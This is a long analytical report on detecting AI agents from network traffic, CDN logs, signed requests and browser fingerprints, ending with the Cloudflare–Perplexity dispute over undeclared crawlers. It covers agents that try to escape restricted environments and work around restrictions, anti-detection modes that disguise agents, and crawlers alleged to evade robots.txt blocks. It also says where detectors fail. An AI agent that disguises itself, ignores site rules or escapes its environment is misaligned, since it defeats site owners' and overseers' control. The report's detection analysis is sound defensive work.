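| YaTC | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| NetMamba | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| TrafficFormer | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

The FlowLens result is especially relevant to operators because an ordinary flow record contains three of the four numbers FlowLens used for each flow in this test: the packet count, the total bytes and the duration. The fourth was the median gap between packets. With all four, FlowLens found a fifth of the malicious runs and raised no false alarms.

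FlowLens, YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer classify each flow separately and then combine the results for the whole run. This may explain their low recall, since a malicious run can consist largely of flows that look ordinary. Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok, which had the highest accuracy at 98.1%, classify the whole run as a single sequence of packets. AWF does too but performed worst, so this approach doesn't guarantee good performance.

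Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Several methods found nearly all the attacks on the web application, in which the agent scanned the site and sent it hostile input. These actions are themselves network traffic, whereas the harm in malicious code lies in its content, which encryption hides. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected only web attacks and missed every run in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment.

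Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse. Li and colleagues suggest that agents writing attack code differ from ordinary coding agents mainly in that they repeatedly try to get around restrictions, call the model more often and change strategy. These behaviors could indicate misuse, but an agent stuck on a difficult bug might show some of them too.

These comparisons rest on very few cases. If TFusion and TrafficFormer found nearly all the web attacks and nothing else, the test set contained about six web attacks and about 14 runs of the other two tasks combined. The web attacks also took place in isolated containers on the researchers' servers, where timing may differ from an attack across the internet.

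### Recognising the kind of work and single actions

Li and colleagues also tested the 13 methods on sorting the runs into five scenarios: engineering work on code and data, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and misuse. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, and NetMamba scored highest. Always guessing the most common scenario would have been right 34% of the time.

Most of the confusion was between general questions and scientific evidence. Overall, the methods labeled 35.1% of the evidence runs as general questions and 22.8% of the question runs as evidence. In both cases the agent searches, reads and writes an answer. An operator that can't tell them apart learns that someone is doing research, but not whether the topic is medical.

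The researchers then retrained eight of the methods on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy was 5.6 percentage points higher with only model calls than with all the traffic, and 4.3 points lower without model calls. With only the remaining tool traffic, the methods still reached accuracies between 39.2% and 62.7%. An operator might therefore get better results by analyzing only traffic to and from the model service's addresses, as long as the agent's model calls cross its network.

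Single actions were even harder to identify. The researchers divided the runs into about 40,000 segments, each covering an action such as a search or a page fetch, and had a language model label them from the agents' logs. They then grouped the labels into 47 types. The eight methods identified the right type for 35.5% to 46.2% of the 2,101 test segments. Always guessing "search" would have been right for 25%.

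The ten most common types of action made up 72% of the segments but accounted for 91% to 96% of each method's correct answers. Few correct answers came from rare actions, which include many of the steps in an attack. The segment boundaries came from the agents' logs. An outside operator would have to find them in the traffic, so its accuracy would probably be lower.

### From the laboratory to a real network

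Researchers had a similar argument about website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper uses the pattern of encrypted packets to guess which site someone is visiting. Many of these studies concern Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues argued that the high accuracy reported in earlier studies depended on unrealistic assumptions. Accuracy fell when users had several tabs open or used a different browser version from the one in the training data. It also fell below 50% in under ten days as websites changed.

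Later work answered some of these objections. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) trained and tested a classifier on genuine Tor traffic. Its accuracy was above 95% when it monitored five popular sites, but below 80% with 25. Other researchers built methods for the problems that Juarez and colleagues had identified. TMWF, ARES and BAPM are meant to handle several tabs at once, and NetCLR is meant to handle changing network conditions.

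All four of these methods are among the 13 in *ANT*, but the dataset doesn't test the abilities that distinguish them. Li and colleagues captured each run in its own isolated network environment, so no method had to separate an agent's packets from those of a video call on the same laptop. They also divided the runs of each task at random between training and testing. The 3,114 runs covered only 659 distinct assignments, so many assignments in the test set probably also appeared in training.

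Agents may also change faster than websites. Li and colleagues used a single version of each agent, such as Claude Code 2.1.212, whose version number suggests frequent releases. A new version might call the model with different timing, and a provider that started padding its output would immediately change the packet sizes of every model call. An operator would need to keep collecting labelled examples, which it could do by running the agents itself.

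Cisco's report is useful here because it includes traffic from live networks. Using data from two service providers, Cisco found that AI traffic had quadrupled in eight months of 2025, though it remained negligible beside video streaming. The AI flows, which were exchanges with models rather than everything agents do, differed from other web traffic in several ways:

| | AI flows | Other web flows |
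|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 1.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Median rate | 338 kilobits a second | 3,803 kilobits a second |
| Median ratio of data received to data sent | 21 | 145 |
| Flows that sent more than they received | about 9% | about 0.5% |

An operator could calculate all of these from unsampled flow records, but sampling would be a serious problem. A flow with the median duration and rate carries about 55 kilobytes, or around 40 full-sized packets. A router that keeps one packet in 1,000 would miss such a flow 96% of the time.

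The differences are also averages over large groups, so they are poor evidence about any single flow. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 flows were AI traffic. At Cisco's rates, about 90 of the AI flows and 495 of the others would send more than they received, so only about 15% of such flows would be AI traffic.

Cisco sells the tool that made these measurements and network equipment that operators might buy to handle more AI traffic. The report gives no error rate for labelling flows as AI. Its figures for agents come from a laboratory test of one research agent on one task, collecting public information about Cisco. The agent consulted 44 sources and generated 26.8 megabytes of traffic, which Cisco puts at 450% more than a person would have generated. That figure could be quite different for another task.

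In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) examined whether the access network distorts these traffic patterns. They collected nearly 10,000 traces of text, image and coding requests to models from three providers, over wired Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G. The timing of the largest bursts was similar on all three networks, so a classifier that relies on it might work on a network it wasn't trained on. Wi-Fi and 5G did disturb the shorter gaps between packets, which matters for methods that depend on the timing of individual tokens.

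The traffic also depended on how the prompt was sent. A program produced one connection with clearly separate stages, while a browser produced several connections at once for the same prompt. Nguyen and colleagues recorded their traffic in isolation, as Li and colleagues did, and statistically modelled single requests rather than agent sessions. They did record one 15-minute coding session, in which a single human request led to 24 further prompts and the traffic shifted between bulk downloads, regular exchanges with the model and highly variable bursts. They left modelling such sessions to future work.

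## What content delivery networks see, and how agents identify themselves

A CDN that decrypts traffic for its customers does not have to infer an agent's actions from packet sizes. When the flight-booking agent searches for fares on an airline's site, the airline's CDN handles an exchange like this one (the details are invented):

| Part of the exchange | Example |
|---|---|
| Page requested | The airline's fare search |
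| Headers | Browser name and version, preferred language, cookie |
| Form data | Boston to Lisbon, 11 May, one adult |
| Response | A success code and a page listing 14 fares |

Headers are lines of technical information that accompany a request. The cookie is a short code the site gave the visitor earlier. It lets the CDN put that visitor's requests in order, from the search and the fares opened to the passenger form and the payment. Unlike a resolver, the CDN can also record whether the purchase went through.

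Scrolling, typing and mouse movements happen inside the browser and often cause no network request. A CDN can still record them by adding a script to the pages it delivers. Cloudflare's Precursor does this for customers who turn it on. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours, across 73,438 zones (roughly, customers' domains).

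The CDN still can't see the user's instruction, the model's reasoning or the agent's requests to sites the CDN doesn't serve. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the agent buys a more expensive one, the CDN may have records of both fares and the purchase, but it can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user wanted a morning departure. When the agent runs in the cloud, the CDN can't see the user either. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that "strip user visibility".

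### When the same company handles model calls

Some CDN companies also sell services to people who build agents, and these give them a different view. Cloudflare has at least three:

| Service | What it does | What passes through Cloudflare's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Workers AI | Runs language models for customers | Prompts and replies |
| AI Gateway | Relays a customer's model calls | Prompts and replies |
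| Browser Run | Runs browsers that agents control | The agent's page loads, including those on sites outside the CDN |

*The agent era*, an explainer about Cloudflare's products, lists logging among the functions of AI Gateway. A builder who used all three services would route most of the agent loop through one company. Cloudflare gets this view only of agents whose builders chose these services, whereas its CDN receives requests from any agent that visits a customer's site. Cloudflare publishes both kinds of data on its *AI Insights* page, which charts the purposes of crawlers visiting customers' sites and, separately, the popularity of models and tasks on Workers AI.

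A CDN could also decrypt model calls if the model service put its servers behind the CDN. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) states that nearly 80% of leading AI companies use Cloudflare. That figure doesn't show how many route their model calls through Cloudflare, since a company might use it only for its public website.

### Labels and addresses

Even a decrypted request may not reveal whether a person or an agent sent it. An agent is declared if it identifies itself in at least one of three ways, and undeclared if it doesn't.

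| Identification | What the site or CDN checks | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent label | A line of text in the headers | Nothing, since any program can send the same text |
| Published address range | The address the request came from | The request came through an address on the operator's list |
| Signed request | A signature, using a published key | Someone with the matching private key made the signature |

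The term "user agent" is older than AI agents and means any software that makes web requests for someone, including an ordinary browser. ChatGPT, for example, labels its requests "ChatGPT-User" when it fetches a page for a user. An agent that drives a browser has a reason to keep the browser's usual label, because some sites use it to decide how to display a page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) lists this as one of the label's drawbacks, along with how easy the label is to copy.

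DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* gives some idea of how often labels are false. DataDome, which sells bot detection, drew its data from more than 400 businesses. In February 2026, it found 16.4 million requests falsely labeled Meta-ExternalAgent, a program that collects training data for Meta, and 7.9 million falsely labeled ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of false labels, at nearly 2.4%.

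The counts are large partly because these labels are common. DataDome recorded a total of 7.9 billion AI requests in January and February. In February, Meta-ExternalAgent accounted for nearly 25% of traffic from the top AI agents and ChatGPT-User for 19.1%. If half of the 7.9 billion requests came in February, and these shares apply to all AI requests that month, then about 1.7% of the Meta-ExternalAgent labels and about 1% of the ChatGPT-User labels were false.

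Most requests with a well-known label therefore seem to be genuine, although DataDome can count only the false labels it recognises. The figures also measure only impersonation, so they leave out agents that mislead a site in other ways, such as by presenting themselves as an ordinary copy of Chrome.

An address is harder to fake than a label, because the site sends its reply to that address. The site can compare the address with a list that the agent's operator publishes, or use reverse DNS to look up the address's name. But an address identifies a machine's place on the network, not the program running on it. Meunier and Major point out that cloud companies own the addresses they rent out and publish their own lists of them. An agent's operator may then publish some of the same addresses, with little to show that it controls them. If other tenants share an address, their traffic would pass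 the same check. Cloudflare tries to prevent this through its rules for verified bots, the bots and agents whose identity it has confirmed. The rules on its *Verified bots* page forbid operators from listing addresses that other services also use.

Address lists can't identify an agent running on a user's laptop, because its requests come from a household's IP address, which the agent's developer neither controls nor knows in advance.

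### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces the address with a cryptographic signature. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024 for signing parts of a web request, to bots and agents. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wrote the current specification. An IETF working group adopted it in September 2026, but it is still a draft. For an agent that runs in the cloud and visits the airline's site, the procedure is as follows:

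1. The agent's operator generates two linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the operator keeps it secret. The public key can check a signature but can't make one.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a fixed location on a domain it controls.
3. Before requesting a page, the agent's software assembles a short text from the parts of the request it will sign. The text must cover the airline's domain and the location of the public key. It also includes the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth.
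4. The software computes a signature from this text and the private key. It sends the signature in the request's headers, along with a list of the signed parts and the location of the public key.
5. The airline's site, or the CDN in front of it, obtains the public key or uses a stored copy. It checks that the signature hasn't expired, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and tests the signature against that text.

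The agent computes s = Sign(private key, m), where m is the text being signed, and the CDN computes Verify(public key, m, s). If anyone changes m, for instance by substituting another domain or a later expiry time, verification fails.

A site can fetch an agent's public key when it receives the agent's first request, so the two need no earlier arrangement. Cloudflare, however, accepts a signature only if the agent's operator has already registered the key.

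The draft does not require an agent to sign the page address or the form data. If the signature covers only the airline's domain and the location of the key, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Encryption hides the signature from outsiders, but the site and its CDN can read it. A log entry with such a signature is therefore evidence that the operator's key signed a request to the airline, but not necessarily that it signed the booking request in the log.

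Expiry times limit this risk. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it does not check for reused signatures. Castle, a bot-detection company, published an example of an OpenAI signature from August 2025 that expired after an hour.

A stolen private key is a more serious problem, since the thief can make new signatures. The operator can remove the public key from its domain, but the draft provides no way to notify sites that have stored a copy. Those sites accept the key until they next refresh their copy, and the sample key file in the draft lets them keep it for a day.

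### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature connects a request to whoever controls the published key. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If ChatGPT's agent books a flight, the airline can use the signature to confirm that the request was signed with OpenAI's key, but not to learn who gave the agent the task or whether that person agreed to the price.

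The protocol also doesn't require operators to keep the same identity, so an operator with a bad reputation can publish a new key on a new domain and start again. Meunier and Major say the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". They warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

Identifying the operator reveals least about the user when many people share a platform. Browserbase, for instance, rents cloud browsers to companies that build agents, so a signature made with its key could come from agents with very different owners and purposes. Cloudflare labels such services "Intermediary" and bots with a single operator "Direct".

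Cloudflare is experimenting with a header in which an intermediary names the party behind a request, such as OpenAI in an example from Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. The site would have to trust the intermediary to fill in the header correctly. Lee and Becker concede that such a system may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

A second approach would distinguish users without naming them. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID". A hash is a code computed from other data, such as an account number, that doesn't directly show the original. A site could use the ID to block one abusive account while admitting other users of the same agent. The site would still not learn what a user had told the agent to do.

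### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare began classifying some agents as "signed agents" in August 2025. Lee, in *The age of agents*, names the first four outside services, and several large companies have followed:

| Service | Signing |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | In Cloudflare's first group, August 2025 |
| Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser | In Cloudflare's first group, August 2025 |
| Cloudflare's Browser Rendering | Signed before August 2025, then joined the category |
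| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Signs browser traffic by default |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests, as an experiment |
| Shopify | Announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots' and agents' requests |

The Amazon entry draws on Rijo and on Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, and the Google entry draws on Rijo alone. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports Shopify's announcement. It also describes Google's signing more broadly than Rijo does, saying that Google has used signatures to identify its bots and crawlers since June 2026. Rijo's narrower account fits Google's advice to keep IP address and reverse DNS checks as the default and use signatures as a supplement.

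Many of these services run browsers in the cloud, where the operator can keep the private key on its own machines. Signing is harder for an agent on a laptop. If a developer shipped one private key inside a program that users install, anyone could extract the key and sign as that agent. The developer could instead sign each request on its own servers, but those servers would first have to receive details of the request. As signing spreads, it may therefore reveal much more about cloud agents than about local ones.

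Cloudflare, Akamai and the web-hosting company Vercel all verify signatures. A CDN can do this for every site it serves, even if the site's owner has never heard of Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare says more than 20% of the web uses its network. The customer determines what happens after the check. Akamai, for example, lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block verified bots.

DataDome reports that 80% of sites do not verify the identity of AI agents. This figure covers verification in general, not just signatures, so it doesn't contradict Cloudflare's. A CDN may check a signature for a site that never uses the result. DataDome also sent requests with false AI labels to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most returned a success code. This shows that senders rarely lose access by using a false label. It doesn't show how many sites tried to check the label, because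 a site that admits every visitor would also return a success code.

Neither figure measures the share of agents' requests that carry a signature, so an outside observer can't tell from them how much of the activity is identifiable. Lumar calls signing "still niche on the open web".

An agent can also sign correctly and still not be recognized by Cloudflare. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, objected early on that operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic to stay listed. It called this both quality control and gatekeeping. Cloudflare has since automated much of the review. Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators* that Cloudflare's software now checks an applicant's address list, reverse DNS or signature, and passes doubtful cases to staff. Cloudflare's directory, BotBase, contains hundreds of bots, but it may omit agents whose operators haven't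 applied.

### How CDNs sort AI traffic

A CDN that knows which program sent a request can group it with others of the same purpose. In July 2026 Cloudflare gave its customers separate controls for three kinds of AI traffic:

| Category | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Collecting material to train or fine-tune a model | OpenAI's GPTBot |
| Search | Building an index from which to answer later questions | Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot |
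| Agent | Doing something for a person, usually while they wait | ChatGPT-User, or Claude operating Chrome |

According to CHEQ, Akamai uses nearly the same categories: training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers. A crawler is a program that collects pages in bulk.

A CDN often can't tell from a request why a bot is fetching a page. One crawler may fetch a page for a search index and another may fetch the same page to train a model, and their requests could be identical apart from the label. The operators then use the page differently on their own machines, where the CDN can't see. Cloudflare therefore asks operators to declare what their bots do. The automatic checks that Laxman describes can confirm that a request comes from the bot it names, but not what the operator does with the page. Cloudflare can change a bot's categories if the bot's documentation or behaviour doesn't match the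 declaration.

Lee and Becker name Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers that combine search with training. Mixed-purpose crawlers like these made up more than 36% of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network in mid-2026. For that activity, even an accurate label doesn't show what a particular request is for.

The "Agent" category also combines two kinds of software that Wang and colleagues treat separately: assistant crawlers, which fetch pages to help a chatbot answer a question, and browsing agents, which operate websites. Checking when a flight lands may take one page request, while booking the flight takes many more and spends the user's money. Cloudflare's full list of 11 behaviours has a separate entry, "Transact", for checkouts and other transactions, and one bot can have several entries. A total for "Agent" doesn't show how often agents act on websites, because it also includes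 chatbots that only read.

A single visit can also involve both a human and an agent. Lee and Elmore describe shoppers who browse a store themselves and then hand the checkout to an assistant. If the assistant works in the shopper's own browser, the label, address and cookie can stay the same. Precursor's data from tens of thousands of domains show sessions passing from human to agent and back. A CDN that assigned each session to one category would misclassify part of such a visit.

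The categories also affect agents' reasons for identifying themselves. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, for domains new to its service, it would block "Training" and "Agent" traffic by default on pages with advertisements. A declared agent would therefore be blocked from those pages unless the site's owner had changed the default. Cloudflare also blocks unverified bots by default, but it can apply that rule to an undeclared agent only if it recognises that the visitor isn't a person.

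## Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome on the user's laptop can book a flight without sending the airline a label, published address or signature of its own. The airline or its CDN can still look for a fingerprint, a pattern of technical or behavioural features from which to infer what software produced some traffic. These features arrive in layers, starting with the first message of the connection, and not every vantage point can collect them all:

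| Layer | Examples | Network operator | Site or its CDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection setup | Encryption methods the software offers | Yes | Yes |
| HTTP details | Which headers it sends, and whether they agree | No | Yes |
| Browser properties | Screen size, fonts, processor cores | No | Mostly through a script in the page |
| Behaviour | Typing, scrolling, mouse movement | No | Only through a script in the page |

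A DNS resolver gets none of this from an ordinary lookup.

### Connection setup and headers

The laptop's software opens a TLS connection with a message listing the protocol versions, encryption methods and optional extensions it supports. Networking libraries differ in what they list, so the message is a clue to which software sent it. JA3, a widely used method, condenses the list into a short code. Chrome later began to shuffle the order of the extensions in its message, which gave a single browser many JA3 codes. JA4 sorts the extensions first, so a message listing A, B, C produces the same code as one listing C, A, B.

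Many programs share a code because it depends on the networking library. It can also depend on the computer. *Whose Agent Are You* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that four of the six agents tested offered encryption methods in one order, while Browser Use and Skyvern offered them in another. The researchers suspect that the host computers caused the difference. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, changes the order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods.

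Encryption hides the HTTP details from the network operator. These include the settings a browser sends when it opens a connection, such as how much data it will accept at once, and the headers, which can contradict one another. In the same study, 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, named one browser in the user-agent label and a different one in another header. About 89% of Browser Use's requests contained combinations of headers that real browsers don't send. Skyvern's headers were the most similar to a human visitor's.

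### Browser properties and behaviour

Once the page loads, a script can read details of the browser and the machine it runs on. *FP-Agent* (Wang and colleagues) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) both used such scripts and found that ChatGPT's cloud agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a personal computer. Local agents are harder to recognise this way because they report the properties of the user's own machine. On the Mac used in *FP-Agent*, OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use all produced the same browser fingerprint.

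The agents differed much more in how they used a page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude for Chrome usually filled in a whole field at once. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed individual keys, with average gaps between keystrokes of 5.3, 9.5 and 1.4 milliseconds. The human participants typed far more slowly and much less evenly. The agents also scrolled in jumps, and their pointers moved to the next place they clicked without crossing the space between.

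A site or its CDN can record all this with a script such as Cloudflare's Precursor, but an internet provider cannot insert a script into an encrypted page.

### How well the fingerprints worked

Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents 1,000 times on a test site, where the agents booked flights, shopped and posted to a forum. They also collected 546 recordings from 56 undergraduates, then trained classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Fayolle and colleagues used honeysites, websites built to attract and record bots. Their dataset contains 1,383 visits by six agents, several older kinds of bot and the researchers themselves.

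The table gives each team's F1 scores for telling the agents apart from one another and from the other visitors:

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection setup | Not tested | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| HTTP details | Not tested separately | 0.79 | Included in the next row |
| Browser properties | 0.82 | Not tested | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | Not tested |
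| Everything the team collected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In Kang and colleagues' study, the combined classifier identified the visitor with 100% accuracy. The average score for connection setup overstates how well the method recognises agents, because it includes conventional crawlers, which are easy to recognise. The six agents alone averaged about 0.58. Gemini's score was zero, because its connections were nearly identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT.

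Network operators have to work with this weakest layer. Fayolle and colleagues could recognise ChatGPT's cloud agent from its JA4 code alone, but agents on a local computer often had the same codes as a person using Chrome on the same computer. A home internet provider carries only the local agents' connections to websites, which are harder to recognise.

A site that wants to respond during a visit also has to decide on partial evidence. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score above 60%, averaged over all the kinds of visitor. Most of the information at that stage came from connection setup and headers, and behaviour became useful later. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute to approach its best score, and the one that used only behaviour needed about three minutes. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site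 relying on behaviour alone might not recognise an agent until it had finished its task.

### Cloudflare's result on the same seven agents

Wang and colleagues also turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free service and sent the seven agents back to their site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory as a verified bot, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The controls also stopped some requests labelled as Anthropic's and Perplexity's bots, but these came from the companies' servers rather than from the agents on the researchers' computers.

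The paper's abstract describes this result as Cloudflare detecting one of the seven agents and *FP-Agent* detecting all seven. However, the researchers measured blocking, and Cloudflare may recognise visitors it lets through. The two systems also had different purposes. Cloudflare's free controls are aimed at AI crawlers and assistants across the web, whereas the researchers' classifier was trained on about 800 recordings of each of these agents on the same site used in the test.

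The addresses researchers test from may also affect the results. Fayolle and colleagues found that another of Cloudflare's free controls, Bot Fight Mode, let through even simple scrapers that openly named themselves. They attribute this to the good reputation of their university's addresses. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that a site's owner can't rely on the free controls to keep out local agents, but it doesn't measure the best that Cloudflare can do.

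### What a perfect score shows

None of these studies shows how often a detector would mistake people for agents on the public web. About 109 of Wang and colleagues' test recordings came from humans, and the combined classifier labelled all of them correctly. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human recordings would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 109 independent ones ((1 − 0.027)^109 ≈ 0.05).

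If agents made up 1% of a site's sessions, an error rate of that size would leave only about 27% of the alarms correct, even if the detector found every agent. For Kang and colleagues' study, which had only 30 human participants, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of up to 9.5%. Wang and colleagues' figure is more uncertain than the calculation suggests, because 56 students made all 546 recordings. Their paper does not mention any step to prevent the same student's recordings from appearing in both the training data and the test data.

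Undergraduates are also a narrow sample. A password manager fills in a field all at once, much as Claude for Chrome does, and someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may never move the mouse. A detector trained on students with ordinary habits could mistake these users for agents more often than others, and the published scores would not show this.

The choice of computers also affected the results. Wang and colleagues' students used their own machines, while the local agents ran on three that belonged to the researchers, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising those three machines. Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use one of the researchers' laptops to protect the participants' privacy. Their classifier recognised humans from connection setup with an F1 score of 0.97, but it may mainly have learned to recognise the laptop. Fayolle and colleagues made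 a fairer comparison by using the same two computers for the local agents and for human browsing, though the only humans were the researchers.

The tasks were scripted, and behaviour changed with the task. When Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser properties kept the score above 0.93, but the agents ran in the same environments as in the training data.

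The two studies report different behaviour for the same products. Wang and colleagues recorded ChatGPT's agent pasting text, whereas Kang and colleagues observed it entering one character at a time. Skyvern pressed keys only in the first study. The teams may have used different versions or settings. A classifier that scored 100% in one study could therefore fail on an agent of the same name in the other.

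### Changing the website, the software or the model

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, measured what happens when test conditions differ from training conditions. They assumed a site already knew its visitor was an agent, and asked which language model was controlling it. They ran 14 models in the same agent software, Midscene.js, on two sets of research questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between them.

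The abstract reports an F1 score of up to 96%, which belongs to one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. Averaged over all 14 models, the score was between 0.73 and 0.79, still about ten times better than guessing. It fell sharply when the researchers changed the conditions:

| What differed between training and test | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73–0.79 |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 0.41–0.56 |
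| The website | 0.26–0.30 |
| The agent software (six models only) | 0.10–0.21 |

Random guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained on one kind of agent software was almost useless on the other. Training on recordings from both kinds brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A CDN would therefore need labelled recordings from many websites and many kinds of agent software before it could identify models across its network.

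Agents that nobody has recorded yet are harder to recognise. The researchers left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier could detect that the model was unfamiliar. On the measure they used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Most results were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, which means the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models in the training data. Yet Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it.

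Lugoloobi and colleagues included no human traffic, so their results don't show whether such a classifier could tell agents from people. Wang and colleagues think the sharp contrast between agents and humans might carry over to new agents better than the differences among agents do, but they could not check this because their test was closed-world.

### Agents with anti-detection modes

Some agent software includes a mode meant to make automation less noticeable. Fayolle and colleagues tested three such modes, one in Browser Use and two in Crawl4AI, an open-source program for collecting web pages. The nine protected honeysites each had a different defence, and two of them combined several. The defences included robots.txt (a file that tells bots which pages to avoid), puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools.

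| Software and mode | Defences passed, of nine |
|---|---|
| Browser Use in the cloud, ordinary | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| Browser Use in the cloud, anti-detection | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, ordinary | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, first anti-detection mode | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, second anti-detection mode | 6 |

The paper concludes that anti-detection modes often make agents easier to detect. That fits two of the three modes, but the third got past one more defence than the ordinary version. The modes barely affected the JA4 codes. Crawl4AI's mode introduced contradictions between browser properties that ordinary visitors rarely show. Browser Use's mode also sent its traffic from a different set of addresses, many of them with poor reputations, so comparing it with the ordinary version doesn't isolate the effect of the disguise.

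Two agents with no documented anti-detection mode, the open-source OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, did better than any of these. Both got past all nine defences when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, but the researchers' own classifier could still recognise them from the combined fingerprints they left on the sites.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In the laboratory, researchers know which agent made each visit, but a CDN has to infer it. A public dispute in August 2025 shows how hard such inferences are to check. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of disguising some of its visits to the websites of Cloudflare's customers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages after they had blocked its two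 declared bots.

Cloudflare tested the complaint in these steps:

1. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily have discovered.
2. It used robots.txt to forbid all bots from visiting, and added rules to block Perplexity's declared bots.
3. It asked Perplexity's service about the sites. According to Cloudflare, the answers described their content in detail.
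4. It examined the visits to the sites. After a block, requests arrived with the label of an ordinary Chrome browser, from addresses that Perplexity had not published.
5. It repeated the test with ChatGPT, whose declared bot read robots.txt and stopped. No other visitor followed. The bot also stopped when Cloudflare removed the restriction from robots.txt and showed it a block page instead.

Cloudflare then looked for the same visitor across its network. It reported 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared bot and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one, which visited tens of thousands of domains. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

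According to CyberScoop, Perplexity's spokesperson responded that the bot "isn't even ours" and that Cloudflare's screenshots showed no content had been accessed. In a longer reply, *Agents or Bots* (2025), Perplexity said that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, and that it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the same figures from Perplexity's post on X.

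By Cloudflare's figures, between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests were undeclared, compared with about 0.2% at most by Perplexity's. If Perplexity is right, no more than 1.5% of the 3 to 6 million requests that Cloudflare attributed to it were its own.

Cloudflare's test with the new domains is good evidence that someone fetched the pages on Perplexity's behalf, because Perplexity's service could not have found their content in an existing search index. ChatGPT behaved differently under the same conditions. Perplexity did not explain in its longer reply how its service had answered the questions. It acknowledged that it sometimes used Browserbase, so the visits to the test sites could have come through Browserbase.

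The total of 3 to 6 million is much less certain. Cloudflare said only that it recognised the crawler through "a combination of machine learning and network signals". If Cloudflare learned the fingerprint of a rented browser from the test visits, that fingerprint could also match visits by the browser service's other customers. TollBit (2025), which sells tools for managing bots, says that browsers from services such as Browserbase typically look like ordinary copies of Chromium, even though different AI developers' agents control them.

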